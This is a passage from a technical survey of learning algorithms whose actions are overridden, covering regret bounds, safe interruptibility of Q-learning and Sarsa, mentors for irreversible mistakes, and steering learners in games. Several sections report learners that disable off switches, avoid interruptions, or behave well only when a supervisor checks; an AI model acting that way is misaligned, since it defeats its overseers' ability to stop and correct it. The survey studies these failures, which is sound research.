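If the manager never lets the shop post A, then $q_t(A)$ is zero and the program has no observations of A to weight. No other algorithm can evaluate A either. Suppose two shops are identical except that A would earn 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. In both shops, B earns 0.5 and the manager replaces every A with C. The program gets the same data in both, so it recommends A the same number of times on average, say $n$.

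1. In the shop where A is good, every recommendation of another price costs at least 0.4, so the regret of the recommendations is at least $0.4(T-n)$.
2. In the shop where A is bad, every recommendation of A costs 0.4, so the regret is at least $0.4n$.
3. These two bounds add up to $0.4T$, so the regret is at least $0.2T$ in one of the shops. That is 2,000 over 10,000 days.

Alon and colleagues prove in general that worst-case regret is linear if no choice ever reveals the reward of some action. A safety filter that wrongly blocks a harmless action therefore also prevents the learner from collecting the data that would expose the mistake. The regret against the best fixed recommendation can still be small, because the blocked action's true value doesn't matter while the block is in place, though it does matter when someone has to decide whether to lift the block.

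Historical data have the same gap. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) finds that learners using records of another system's decisions can fail catastrophically if that system never chose some of the actions. One remedy is to limit the learner to actions that appear in the records. Another is to limit how far its policy can depart from the policy that produced the records.

The shop needs another source of information to find out whether A is worth posting. Suppose it can close for a day and run a market test that shows what every price would have earned. Alon and colleagues' results imply that the best possible worst-case regret of the recommendations then grows as $T^{2/3}$. This is faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ of an ordinary bandit problem, because the shop loses a day's profit each time it learns about A.

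## Interruptions whose effects last

An override can change the situations the learner faces later, as well as the reward in the current round. For example, if a technician carries a robot indoors, the robot has to continue from there. In the settings discussed so far, an override mostly affected only its own round, except when customers remembered yesterday's price.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. In each round the learner is in one of several states. The state and the executed action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, and nothing earlier matters. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, usually with a discount $\gamma$ below 1, so that a reward $k$ rounds ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one in the current round.

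Suppose the shop now has two prices, regular and promotional, and two kinds of day, ordinary and busy.

| Day | Price | Profit | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Regular | 0.9 | Ordinary |
| Ordinary | Promotional | 1 | Busy |
| Busy | Regular | 0 | Ordinary |
| Busy | Promotional | 1 | Ordinary |

With a discount factor of 0.5, always posting the promotional price, starting from an ordinary day, is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while always posting the regular price is worth 1.8. Suppose the manager dislikes crowds and posts the regular price on a random half of busy days, whatever the program recommends. Always recommending the promotional price is then worth only 1.67, and it is better to recommend the regular price on ordinary days.

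### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

This example is a version of one in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) argue there that the program should still learn to recommend the promotional price. Their motivating case is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Outside work therefore averages 0.5, and the robot may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task. Worse, a learner that loses reward through interruptions may learn to disable the off button.

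Their model of an interruption has three parts: a function $I(s)$ that determines whether to interrupt in state $s$, a policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ that then takes over, and a probability $\theta_t$ that the interruption takes effect. If the learner's own policy is $\pi$, the executed action has probabilities

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The probability $\theta_t$ describes how reliably the button works once someone has pressed it, and it must rise to 1 over time.

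A learner is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some such sequence $\theta_t$ makes its own policy as good in the limit as the best policy without interruptions. Both policies are compared from the states the learner has actually reached, assuming no further interruptions. A weaker version requires only that the average shortfall go to zero. Like the regret of the recommendations, this standard measures how good the learner's choices would be if they took effect.

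### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two common algorithms for Markov decision processes. Both keep a table whose entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on. Suppose the executed action earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$. Both algorithms move the entry for the state and action just used part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}),$$

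where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action executed in the next round. Without overrides, and with exploration that slowly fades, both learn the best policy. The manager's interruptions separate them:

1. On an ordinary day the program posts the promotional price. The shop earns 1, and the next day is busy.
2. On the busy day, the manager posts the regular price and the shop earns 0.
3. Q-learning's target for the first day is 1 plus half the larger of the two busy-day entries. The manager's choice doesn't affect it. The zero goes into the busy-day entry for the regular price, where it belongs.
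4. Sarsa's target for the first day is 1 plus half the busy-day entry for the regular price, because that is the price the shop posted. The interruption therefore lowers the estimated value of starting a promotion.

If the manager keeps interrupting half of the busy days, the tables settle at these values:

| Day and price | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, promotional | 2.00 | 1.70 |
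| Ordinary, regular | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| Busy, promotional | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Busy, regular | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Q-learning recommends promotions on ordinary days, while Sarsa switches to the regular price once the manager interrupts more than 30% of busy days. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that standard Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, differs only in that it draws $a_{\text{next}}$ from the program's own policy even when the manager executed something else. Its table then converges to the same values as Q-learning's.

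Both results require the learner to see overrides, because it updates the entry for the executed action. This rule, called execution crediting, fails when the overrider has private information about the outcome. That problem does not arise in the model, where interruptions depend only on the state and independent randomness.

The theorem also concerns only the limit and does not bound what the shop loses in the first 10,000 days, so it is weaker than the regret bounds for Hedge and Exp3. But safe interruptibility does not require a small table. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version for an idealised learner that can handle any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the learner. They leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy are as easy to repair as Sarsa.

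### Why the button must sometimes fail

Q-learning converges only if the learner executes every action in every state infinitely often. If the manager always blocked the promotional price on busy days, the program would have no data on that price for those days, just as it would have none on an always-blocked price in a bandit problem. This is why $\theta_t$ has to approach 1 gradually.

Suppose that on the $n$th visit to a state, the program picks a random action with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry, and that an interruption fails with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $K$ actions, the program then explores any particular action, without interruption, with probability at least $1/(Kn)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the program tries the action infinitely often. If interruptions instead failed with probability $1/n$, the chance would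 shrink as $n^{-3/2}$ and the sum would be finite. The program would then eventually stop trying any action that needs both exploration and a failed interruption.

Something that happens infinitely often can still be very rare. With two actions, if someone presses the button on every visit, the first schedule guarantees on average only about five uninterrupted trials in 10,000 visits and seven in a million visits. Orseau and Armstrong's other schedule, which uses $1/\log t$ for both probabilities, produces more exploration, but the button fails 11% of the time at round 10,000, compared with 1% on the ten-thousandth visit under the first schedule.

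### When one learner's interruptions teach another

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can learn to follow too closely because this prevents the interruptions. Adam may then not dare to brake on a snowy bend, even though he still can.

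With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so "optimal without interruptions" no longer has a clear meaning. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions leave enough exploration and don't change how a learner updates its table after a given action in a given state. These conditions protect each learning step, but interruptions may still affect which of several possible equilibria the learners reach.

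Q-learners meet this requirement if they observe every agent's executed action and keep a separate entry for each combination of actions. Learners that track only their own actions can fail. Suppose two robots each earn 1 if they choose the same side of a corridor and 0 otherwise. The second robot currently picks a side at random one time in ten and otherwise goes right, so it goes left 5% of the time. If an operator forces it right with probability 0.9, it goes left only 0.5% of the time. The first robot's average reward for going left then falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and it cannot identify the cause from its own actions and rewards.

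The remedy is to tell every learner whenever any of them is interrupted, and to have all of them discard that round. This works because the operator decides whether to interrupt before the round's outcome, as when Hedge skips the days a manager takes over. If the operator decided afterward, the discarded rounds could be the ones that led to a particular state, which would make that state look unreachable.

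Exploration also becomes harder, because all the learners may have to explore and escape interruption in the same round. With two learners, the square roots in the first schedule have to become fourth roots, so an interruption still fails 10% of the time on the ten-thousandth visit. (The paper uses the $m$th root for $m$ learners, but the probabilities of exploring then have a finite sum, so the argument needs the $2m$th root.)

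### Which algorithms ignore overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a wider class of overrides. In its modified-action Markov decision process, action $a$ is executed with probability $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, which may depend on the learner's whole policy $\pi$ as well as the current state $s$. This covers both a worn motor and a supervisor who checks what the learner would do in other situations before letting it act.

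| Algorithm | What it learns from | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best next action in its table | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | a next action drawn from its own policy | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | the next action actually executed | allows for later overrides, but not for one of the current action |
| Evolution strategies | the total reward of each whole policy it tries | adapts fully |

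Virtual Sarsa follows the same idea as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is the standard Sarsa algorithm. Virtual Sarsa evaluates its own policy but still ignores overrides. This contradicts an earlier explanation that algorithms adapt to overrides if they evaluate the policy they are following, as Sarsa does, and ignore them otherwise.

Empirical Sarsa adapts only partly to the overrides. In the shop it avoids promotions on ordinary days, but on busy days it still recommends the promotional price, however often the manager replaces it. It may also have no stable policy to converge to. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the override applies only when the policy chooses a certain action with probability 1, and no policy is best according to the estimates learned while following it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, provided every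 action is executed in every state infinitely often. Random choices by the learner don't ensure this, because the override rule can cancel them.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task with a flaw in its reward. The learner chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the one it did not choose. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the learner enters reality, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a reward of −3.

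All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column gives the average reward that follows from it.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

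Evolution strategies earned the most reward by finding a policy that behaves well when the supervisor checks it and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, despite their poor rewards, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so discovers the flaw.

But ignoring overrides is not always safer. In a second task, a supervisor could stop the learner unless the learner first disabled an off switch. In a third, the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky.

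A designer can get both right by choosing which action to record. If Q-learning records the action it recommended instead of the one executed, it treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This method, recommendation crediting, works only if the override depends on nothing more than the state and the recommendation.

An algorithm can adapt to an intervention only while it is still learning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions made before a system settles on its policy, to which it may adapt, from those made afterwards, to which it cannot. A pricing program with a fixed policy will not adapt to a new manager, whichever algorithm produced that policy.

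### When the overrides will continue

Learning to ignore overrides is the wrong goal if they will never stop. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, have in mind failing robot parts and patients who forget their medication. In their model an adversary takes over each round with a known probability $\rho$ and executes the worst action. The learner works in episodes of $H$ rounds, always from the same starting state. The best achievable value in round $h$ is

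$$V_h(s) = (1-\rho)\max_a Q_h(s,a) + \rho\min_a Q_h(s,a),$$

where $Q_h(s,a)$ is the reward for $a$ plus the expected value of the next state. A planner who knows the rewards and transitions can solve this backwards from the last round.

Take a two-day episode in the shop that starts on an ordinary day, with $\rho = 0.2$ and no discounting. The program should recommend the promotional price on the second day in any case. If that day is busy, it is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If it is ordinary, it is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Adding the first day's profit gives the two-day total for each price the shop might post on the first day:

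| Price posted on the first day | Without overrides | With overrides on the second day |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Regular | 1.90 | 1.88 |

A safely interruptible program should recommend the promotional price on the first day, while a program that allows for continuing overrides should recommend the regular price. The recommendations differ whenever $\rho$ is above one in nine. The right goal depends on whether the manager is staying, which cannot be determined from more sales data.

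When the rewards and transitions are unknown, Liu and colleagues' algorithm trains in a simulator and creates the overrides itself. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each action's value. With probability $1-\rho$ it executes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and otherwise the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. The gap between the two estimates bounds how much worse its current policy can be than the best one.

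With $S$ states, $K$ actions and a large number $N$ of episodes, the regret is of order $\sqrt{SKH^3N}$ up to logarithms, which is the best possible order. Regret compares the learner's policy with the best policy, each facing its own worst-case adversary. This is therefore similar to regret against the best fixed recommendation, except that the overrides are hypothetical. A simpler version that does not estimate the transition probabilities has regret with a leading term $H$ times larger.

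Liu and colleagues trained their algorithm with $\rho = 0.2$ on two standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and crossing a grid beside a cliff, where each step subtracts 1 from the reward and a fall subtracts 100. They then replaced some of its actions, either at random or with a fixed harmful action such as a step towards the cliff. The algorithm generally earned much more reward than a similar one trained without overrides. But the designer has to choose $\rho$ in advance, and preparing for the worst action is too cautious if the overrides are random or come from a manager who knows better.

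### Mistakes nobody can undo

The theorems about Q-learning assume that the learner can get from every state to every other. That assumption fails for a surgical robot, which can't return to the state before a fatal error. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell which is which.

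A single override or wrong first action can reduce the learner's reward in every later round, as with the opponent who has unlimited memory. A benchmark that starts from the learner's current state does not measure this loss, because all actions are equally good once the learner is in Hell. Plaut and colleagues criticise such benchmarks. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility relies on one, so a robot can count as safely interruptible even after an interruption has wrecked it.

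Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that average regret is also too weak a standard. Suppose a learner makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and each mistake carries a 5% risk of disaster. The added risk averages only 0.0005 per round, but the chance of avoiding disaster in every round is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. They therefore multiply the chances of avoiding disaster in each round, and require total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero.

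To make this possible, they add a mentor whom the learner can ask what to do. When the learner asks, the mentor's action takes effect, so a query works like an override that the learner requests. Regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding disaster and the learner's. The learner should also ask the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds.

Even with a mentor, avoiding disaster is impossible in general. Suppose situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, and the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action carries an average risk of disaster of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds must guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding disaster is about 1 in 80,000, even though the mentor's actions carry no risk.

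The positive result needs two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without disasters. Second, the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones. The algorithm then combines two rules:

1. It runs Hedge over the policies that the mentor might be following, and asks for help in randomly chosen rounds to update the weights. This limits the number of mistakes.
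2. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action that Hedge now proposes. This limits the cost of each mistake.

If $n$ numbers describe a situation, total regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. With $n = 1$ and a million rounds, these expressions give 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for questions. With $n = 10$ they give 0.52 and about 720,000, so the learner would ask the mentor in most rounds.

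The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible effects, where the learner also has to earn a high reward. Its benchmark is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so a learner that ends up in Hell keeps accumulating regret if the mentor would have avoided it. Under similar assumptions, both this regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than $T$, even with infinitely many states. The regret bound weakens as the number of dimensions $n$ grows, from $T^{3/4}$ for $n = 1$ to $T^{21/22}$ for $n = 10$. Because the benchmark is the mentor's reward, a learner can meet this guarantee by copying a mentor who makes poor decisions.

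## Several learners at once, one of them overridden

When several learners play a game, overriding one player's action also changes the others' rewards. Suppose two players repeat rock-paper-scissors 10,000 times, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Both use Hedge, and after each round they learn what every move would have earned against the other player's executed move. In 500 of the rounds, somebody overrides player 1. Nobody overrides player 2, but it has to learn against an opponent that doesn't always play the move Hedge recommends.

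### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose a mediator draws one action for each player from a known joint distribution $\sigma$ and privately suggests to each player its own action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the suggestions and always playing one fixed action. It is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain even by seeing each suggestion and replacing it according to some rule. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's action independently.

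Let $u_i(a)$ be player $i$'s reward from the combination $a$, and let $a_{-i}$ be the other players' actions. A coarse correlated equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ satisfies, for every player $i$ and every action $a'$,

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\big(u_i(a', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big) \leq \varepsilon.$$

For a correlated equilibrium, the same must hold with $f(a_i)$ in place of $a'$, for every replacement rule $f$.

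These conditions restate the definitions of external and swap regret. Let $\sigma$ be the record of past play, so that the mediator picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and suggests the actions the players took in that round. The most a player could gain by switching to a fixed action is its external regret divided by $T$, and the most it could gain by using a replacement rule is its swap regret divided by $T$. If every player has an external regret of at most 74 over 10,000 rounds, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium with error 0.0074. Only the record has to approach equilibrium, so the players' current behaviour may keep changing.

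### Who pays for the overrides

Player 2's regret bound of 74 still holds when its opponent is overridden, because Hedge's bound applies to any sequence of rewards and the overrides only change which sequence occurs. The bound only requires that the overrider not see player 2's current move before acting. An overrider who saw it could win every round it overrode, and player 2's regret would then grow by about half a unit per override if player 2 mixed its moves evenly.

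Player 1's regret on its executed actions is at most 574, the same bound as for the shop. The record of executed actions is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium with error 0.0574 for player 1 and 0.0074 for player 2. In general, $m$ overrides add at most $m/T$ to the overridden player's error and nothing to anyone else's. For correlated equilibrium, they add at most $2m/T$ to the overridden player's error. With the earlier swap-regret bound of 363, the correlated equilibrium errors are 0.136 for player 1 and 0.036 for player 2.

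Rock-paper-scissors is equivalent to a zero-sum game because the two players' scores always add up to 1. In such games, low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium. Let $u(a,b)$ be player 1's reward, $G$ its total reward, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the frequencies with which the two players executed each action.

1. Always using $a$ would have earned player 1 a total of $T\,u(a,\bar y)$, so its regret is $R_1 = T\max_a u(a,\bar y) - G$.
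2. Player 2 wants $G$ to be small, so its regret is $R_2 = G - T\min_b u(\bar x,b)$.
3. Adding the two cancels $G$:

$$\max_a u(a,\bar y) - \min_b u(\bar x,b) = \frac{R_1+R_2}{T} \leq \frac{R_1^{\text{rec}}+R_2+m}{T}.$$

If the players drew their moves independently from $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, player 1's average reward would lie between the two terms on the left, so neither player could gain more than the difference between those terms by deviating. If each player's regret is 74 and there are 500 overrides, that difference is at most 648/10,000, or about 0.065, compared with 0.015 without overrides. Tsuchiya and colleagues credit the version without overrides to Freund and Schapire (1999).

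This bound requires player 1's recommendations to have small regret, which hidden overrides under bandit feedback can prevent. In that case, if the override rule never changes, average play approaches an equilibrium of a different game. Suppose both players use Exp3 and every "rock" that player 1 recommends is changed to "scissors". Exp3 still has low regret against the best fixed recommendation, so player 1 learns to play a game in which it has only paper and scissors. In the equilibrium of that game, player 1 executes paper a third of the time and scissors otherwise, while player 2 plays rock a third of the time and scissors otherwise. Player 1 earns 1/3 a round instead of 1/2. Player 2 gains the difference because player 1 never executes rock, even though player 2 doesn't know that overrides exist.

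### The fast rates that overrides endanger

Hedge's bound grows with $\sqrt T$ because it allows for rewards that change in the worst possible way. Other learners usually change their behaviour gradually, so the rewards they generate are easier to predict. Optimistic Hedge uses this by counting the latest round twice:

$$p_t(a) \propto \exp\Big(\eta\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} r_s(a) + r_{t-1}(a)\Big)\Big).$$

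The second copy of $r_{t-1}(a)$ is a guess at the next round's reward. If both players in a zero-sum game use this algorithm with a suitable constant step size, their regret stays below a fixed multiple of $\log K$, however long they play. These results need more than ordinary full feedback. Each player must see the average reward of each of its actions under the others' current probabilities, because the randomness of individual draws would make regret grow like $\sqrt T$ again.

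An override breaks the pattern because player 2's rewards jump when the override begins and again when it ends. In the standard fix, a player switches to a cautious step size when it sees signs that an opponent is not following the algorithm. But a few early overrides can trigger the switch, leaving the player with only the $\sqrt T$ guarantee even if its opponent follows the algorithm from then on.

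Tsuchiya and colleagues replace the switch with a step size that shrinks gradually as the observed rewards fluctuate. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the two players' total deviations from their recommendations, with each override again counting as at most 2. In a zero-sum game, player 1's regret on its executed actions is at most of order

$$\sqrt{(\log K + C_1 + C_2)\log K} + C_1,$$

and the square-root term never exceeds the order of $\sqrt{T\log K}$. Player 1's own deviations enter linearly, while its opponent's enter only through the square root. The argument has three steps:

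1. Each player's regret is at most a term that grows with the square root of its opponent's movement, minus a multiple of its own movement. Movement here means the sum of squared changes in the probabilities from round to round, and overrides add to what the opponent sees.
2. The two regrets on the executed actions cannot add up to less than zero, because their sum is $T$ times the difference in the zero-sum derivation above. If the players moved a great deal, the subtracted terms would push the sum below zero. Total movement is therefore at most of order $\log K + C_1 + C_2$.
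3. Putting this limit back into the first step gives the square root.

Suppose player 1's manager overrides it 500 times in a million rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, player 2's regret is then of order $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, instead of $\sqrt T = 1000$. But if the manager keeps overriding one round in twenty, the deviation grows in proportion to $T$, so player 2's regret is again of order $\sqrt T$. The players don't need to know the number of overrides in advance. Tsuchiya and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than the square root in general, because in some games the overrides force at least one player's recommendations to have regret of that order.

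Faster learning does less to reduce the distance from equilibrium. In the earlier example, 500 of the 648 units came from the overrides, so even two algorithms with no regret at all would only reduce the bound from 0.065 to 0.05.

The same paper also covers games with $N$ players and any rewards, where it aims for low swap regret. Without overrides, swap regret is of order $NK^{5/2}\log T$. Deviations add one term that grows with the square root of all players' total deviations and another that grows linearly with the player's own. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes the need to know the range of the rewards beforehand. Its zero-sum algorithm keeps the square-root guarantee against an opponent's overrides, but its algorithm for many players does not.

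External regret in general games took longer to bring down. According to Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, the best rate fell from $\sqrt T$ to $T^{1/4}$ in 2015 and later to $\log T$. They, and independently Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, have now reached a bound that does not grow with time. Their algorithm predicts the next rewards from the last $N+1$ rounds instead of from the last one. If every player follows it, each player's regret stays below

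$$45(N+1)^3\big(16 + 4\log K + \log^2 K\big)$$

for rewards between −1 and 1, or half that for rewards between 0 and 1. For two players with three actions, the halved bound is about 13,100. No learner can lose that much in 10,000 rounds, and the bound drops below Hedge's ordinary one only after some 310 million rounds. The result settles a long-standing theoretical question, but it promises nothing useful for a run of ordinary length.

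Abbadi and colleagues return to a switching rule to protect against players who deviate. A learner follows the new algorithm until its own regret exceeds the bound, then switches permanently to a safe algorithm such as Hedge. If all players follow the rule, nobody switches. If others deviate, the learner's average regret still goes to zero. But regret rises by at most 1 per round, so in the example the learner cannot switch during the first 13,100 rounds, whatever its opponent does. Once it switches, it stays with the slower algorithm even after the overrides stop.

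All these results concern average play. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* studies whether the players' current probabilities also settle down in zero-sum games and in harmonic games, where a change that benefits one player always gives another a reason to move away. In harmonic games, plain Hedge can keep returning close to earlier probabilities, while optimistic algorithms approach the set of Nash equilibria. The paper extends this convergence to players who deviate from their algorithms, as long as the total deviation over unlimited play is finite. The total is finite if a manager steps in 500 times and then stops, but not if the manager steps in every twentieth round.

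### Steering the other player

Overrides can change player 2's earnings even when player 2 has low regret, because an overrider can choose player 1's actions to change what player 2 learns.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a player who knows the game and faces a no-regret learner. An overrider with full control of player 1 is in the same position. The paper's benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, the most that player 1 could earn per round by publicly committing to a mixture of actions and letting player 2 choose its best reply. $V$ is never lower than what player 1 earns in a Nash equilibrium.

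The following game is from their paper, with 0.1 replacing a number that shrinks as $T$ grows. Each cell gives player 1's reward, then player 2's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

For player 1, Bottom is never worse than Top and sometimes better. If both players use Hedge without overrides, player 1 therefore soon recommends Bottom about 90% of the time, and player 2 responds with Mid. Over 10,000 rounds player 1 earns about −19,700 and player 2 about 7,800. (These and the following totals assume that each learner sees its average rewards under the other's probabilities, with step sizes tuned for 10,000 rounds.)

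The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. A manager can get close to it by turning every recommendation into Top. Left is then player 2's best reply, and player 2 loses at least 0.1 in every round in which it plays anything else, so if its regret is at most $R$, it can do so in at most $10R$ rounds. Against Hedge, player 1 earns about −960 in total, so always playing Top, though apparently inferior, raises its total by nearly 19,000. Deng and colleagues prove that player 1 can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value $V$ per round in this way against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning never better than some mixture of its other actions.

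The manager can do much better still by overriding player 1 only in the first half of the run:

| Rounds | Player 1 executes | Player 2 mostly plays | Total reward Left, Mid and Right would have earned player 2 by the end | Player 1 earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 2 |

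In the second half, Mid is player 2's best reply, but its poor record from the first half keeps Hedge from playing it until the last few rounds. Player 1 earns about 7,850 in total, or 0.79 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. The plan takes about 4,900 overrides, all in the first half, because player 1's own algorithm recommends Bottom after that.

Player 2 ends with about −28 instead of 7,800. Its external regret is only 28, because no fixed action would have earned more than 0 against player 1's moves, so the guarantee held despite the lost earnings. Player 1's regret is just as misleading. The overrides raised its earnings by more than 27,000, yet its executed actions have a regret of about 1,800. This is because Bottom would have beaten Top in the early rounds when player 2 played Right. Both regret figures treat the other player's moves as fixed, but the purpose of the overrides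 was to change those moves.

The same plan works against any learner that Deng and colleagues call mean-based, meaning one that rarely picks an action whose total past reward is far below another's. Hedge and common variants of Exp3 are mean-based. The overrider needs to know the rewards in the game but not which of these algorithms player 2 uses. Deng and colleagues left open how much an overrider can gain in general. They show that, for an overrider who fixes its plan in advance, the problem amounts to steering a point whose coordinates are the total rewards of player 2's actions, but they could not say how to compute the best route.

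### What low swap regret prevents

In the example, player 2's swap regret is about 4,000, because it played Right in about 4,450 late rounds where Mid would have earned 1 more and in only about 455 early rounds where Mid would have earned 1 less. A learner with low swap regret would have had to switch to Mid, and the plan would have failed.

Deng and colleagues prove that player 1 cannot earn more than $V$ per round in the long run if player 2 is a learner with no swap regret. We can group the rounds by the action player 2 used. If player 2 has low swap regret, its action in each group large enough to matter was nearly a best reply to player 1's average behaviour in those rounds. $V$ is by definition the most that player 1 can earn when player 2 replies optimally to a mixture, so player 1 cannot earn much more than $V$ per round in any such group.

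Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection in two cases. In a constant-sum game, player 2's regret bound limits player 1's payoff. If player 2 has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, because the gain from swapping the two actions equals the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other.

A no-swap-regret learner prevents an overrider from profiting by changing strategy over time, but the overrider can still profit by committing to a fixed strategy. The manager who always executes Top still gets close to $V = 0$ a round against such a learner, compared with the −2 a round that player 1 earned without overrides.

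### When the steerer does not know what the learner wants

An overrider may not know player 2's rewards. *Robust Learning with Private Information* shows that this ignorance need not help the learner if the learner's private information never changes.

In the paper's simplest example, an advertiser bids high or low for an advertising slot in every round. A platform sets a minimum price, which the advertiser pays if it bids high. Suppose the slot is worth either 0.2 or 0.3 to the advertiser, with equal probability, and only the advertiser knows which. If the platform had to choose one permanent price, it would choose 0.2, because the slot would always sell at that price but only half the time at 0.3. An advertiser who values the slot at 0.3 would then gain 0.1 per round.

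A platform that adapts can take nearly all of this:

1. It charges 0.25 for a while. Bidding high now earns one type of advertiser 0.05 and costs the other 0.05. If the advertiser's regret over this period is $R$, it makes the wrong bid in at most about $20R$ rounds, so a long enough test reveals its type.
2. It then charges 0.29 or 0.19 for the rest of the run. Bidding high still earns 0.01, so the advertiser's algorithm learns to do it.

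The test takes up a vanishing share of the rounds as the run gets longer, and the final price can be as close to the advertiser's value as the platform likes. The paper proves that this extraction works against every algorithm with no external regret, including those with no swap regret. This does not contradict Deng and colleagues, because once the platform knows the advertiser's value, the Stackelberg value is the whole surplus, so limiting the platform to that value does not protect any of the advertiser's surplus. UCB is also vulnerable if there are more actions than types.

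The remedy has to give up the no-regret guarantee, because that guarantee makes the advertiser reveal its type. The paper's algorithm first tries every action equally often, whatever the slot is worth to the advertiser. It then settles on a good action and compares the prices and outcomes with those from the trial period. If they differ by more than chance can explain, it stops trading forever. A platform that knows about this threat does best by behaving as if its policy were fixed, and in the long run the advertiser keeps at least what the best fixed policy would have left it. If the policy really is fixed, one version of the algorithm also learns at the usual $\sqrt T$ rate, up to logarithmic factors.

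The threat depends on the platform knowing the algorithm and on the advertiser being able to leave without losing anything. Any detectable change also triggers it, whatever the cause. If an employee overrode the platform's price for long enough to shift the averages, the advertiser would leave for good, even though nobody had tried to exploit the advertiser.

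## Price competition when one seller's prices come from elsewhere

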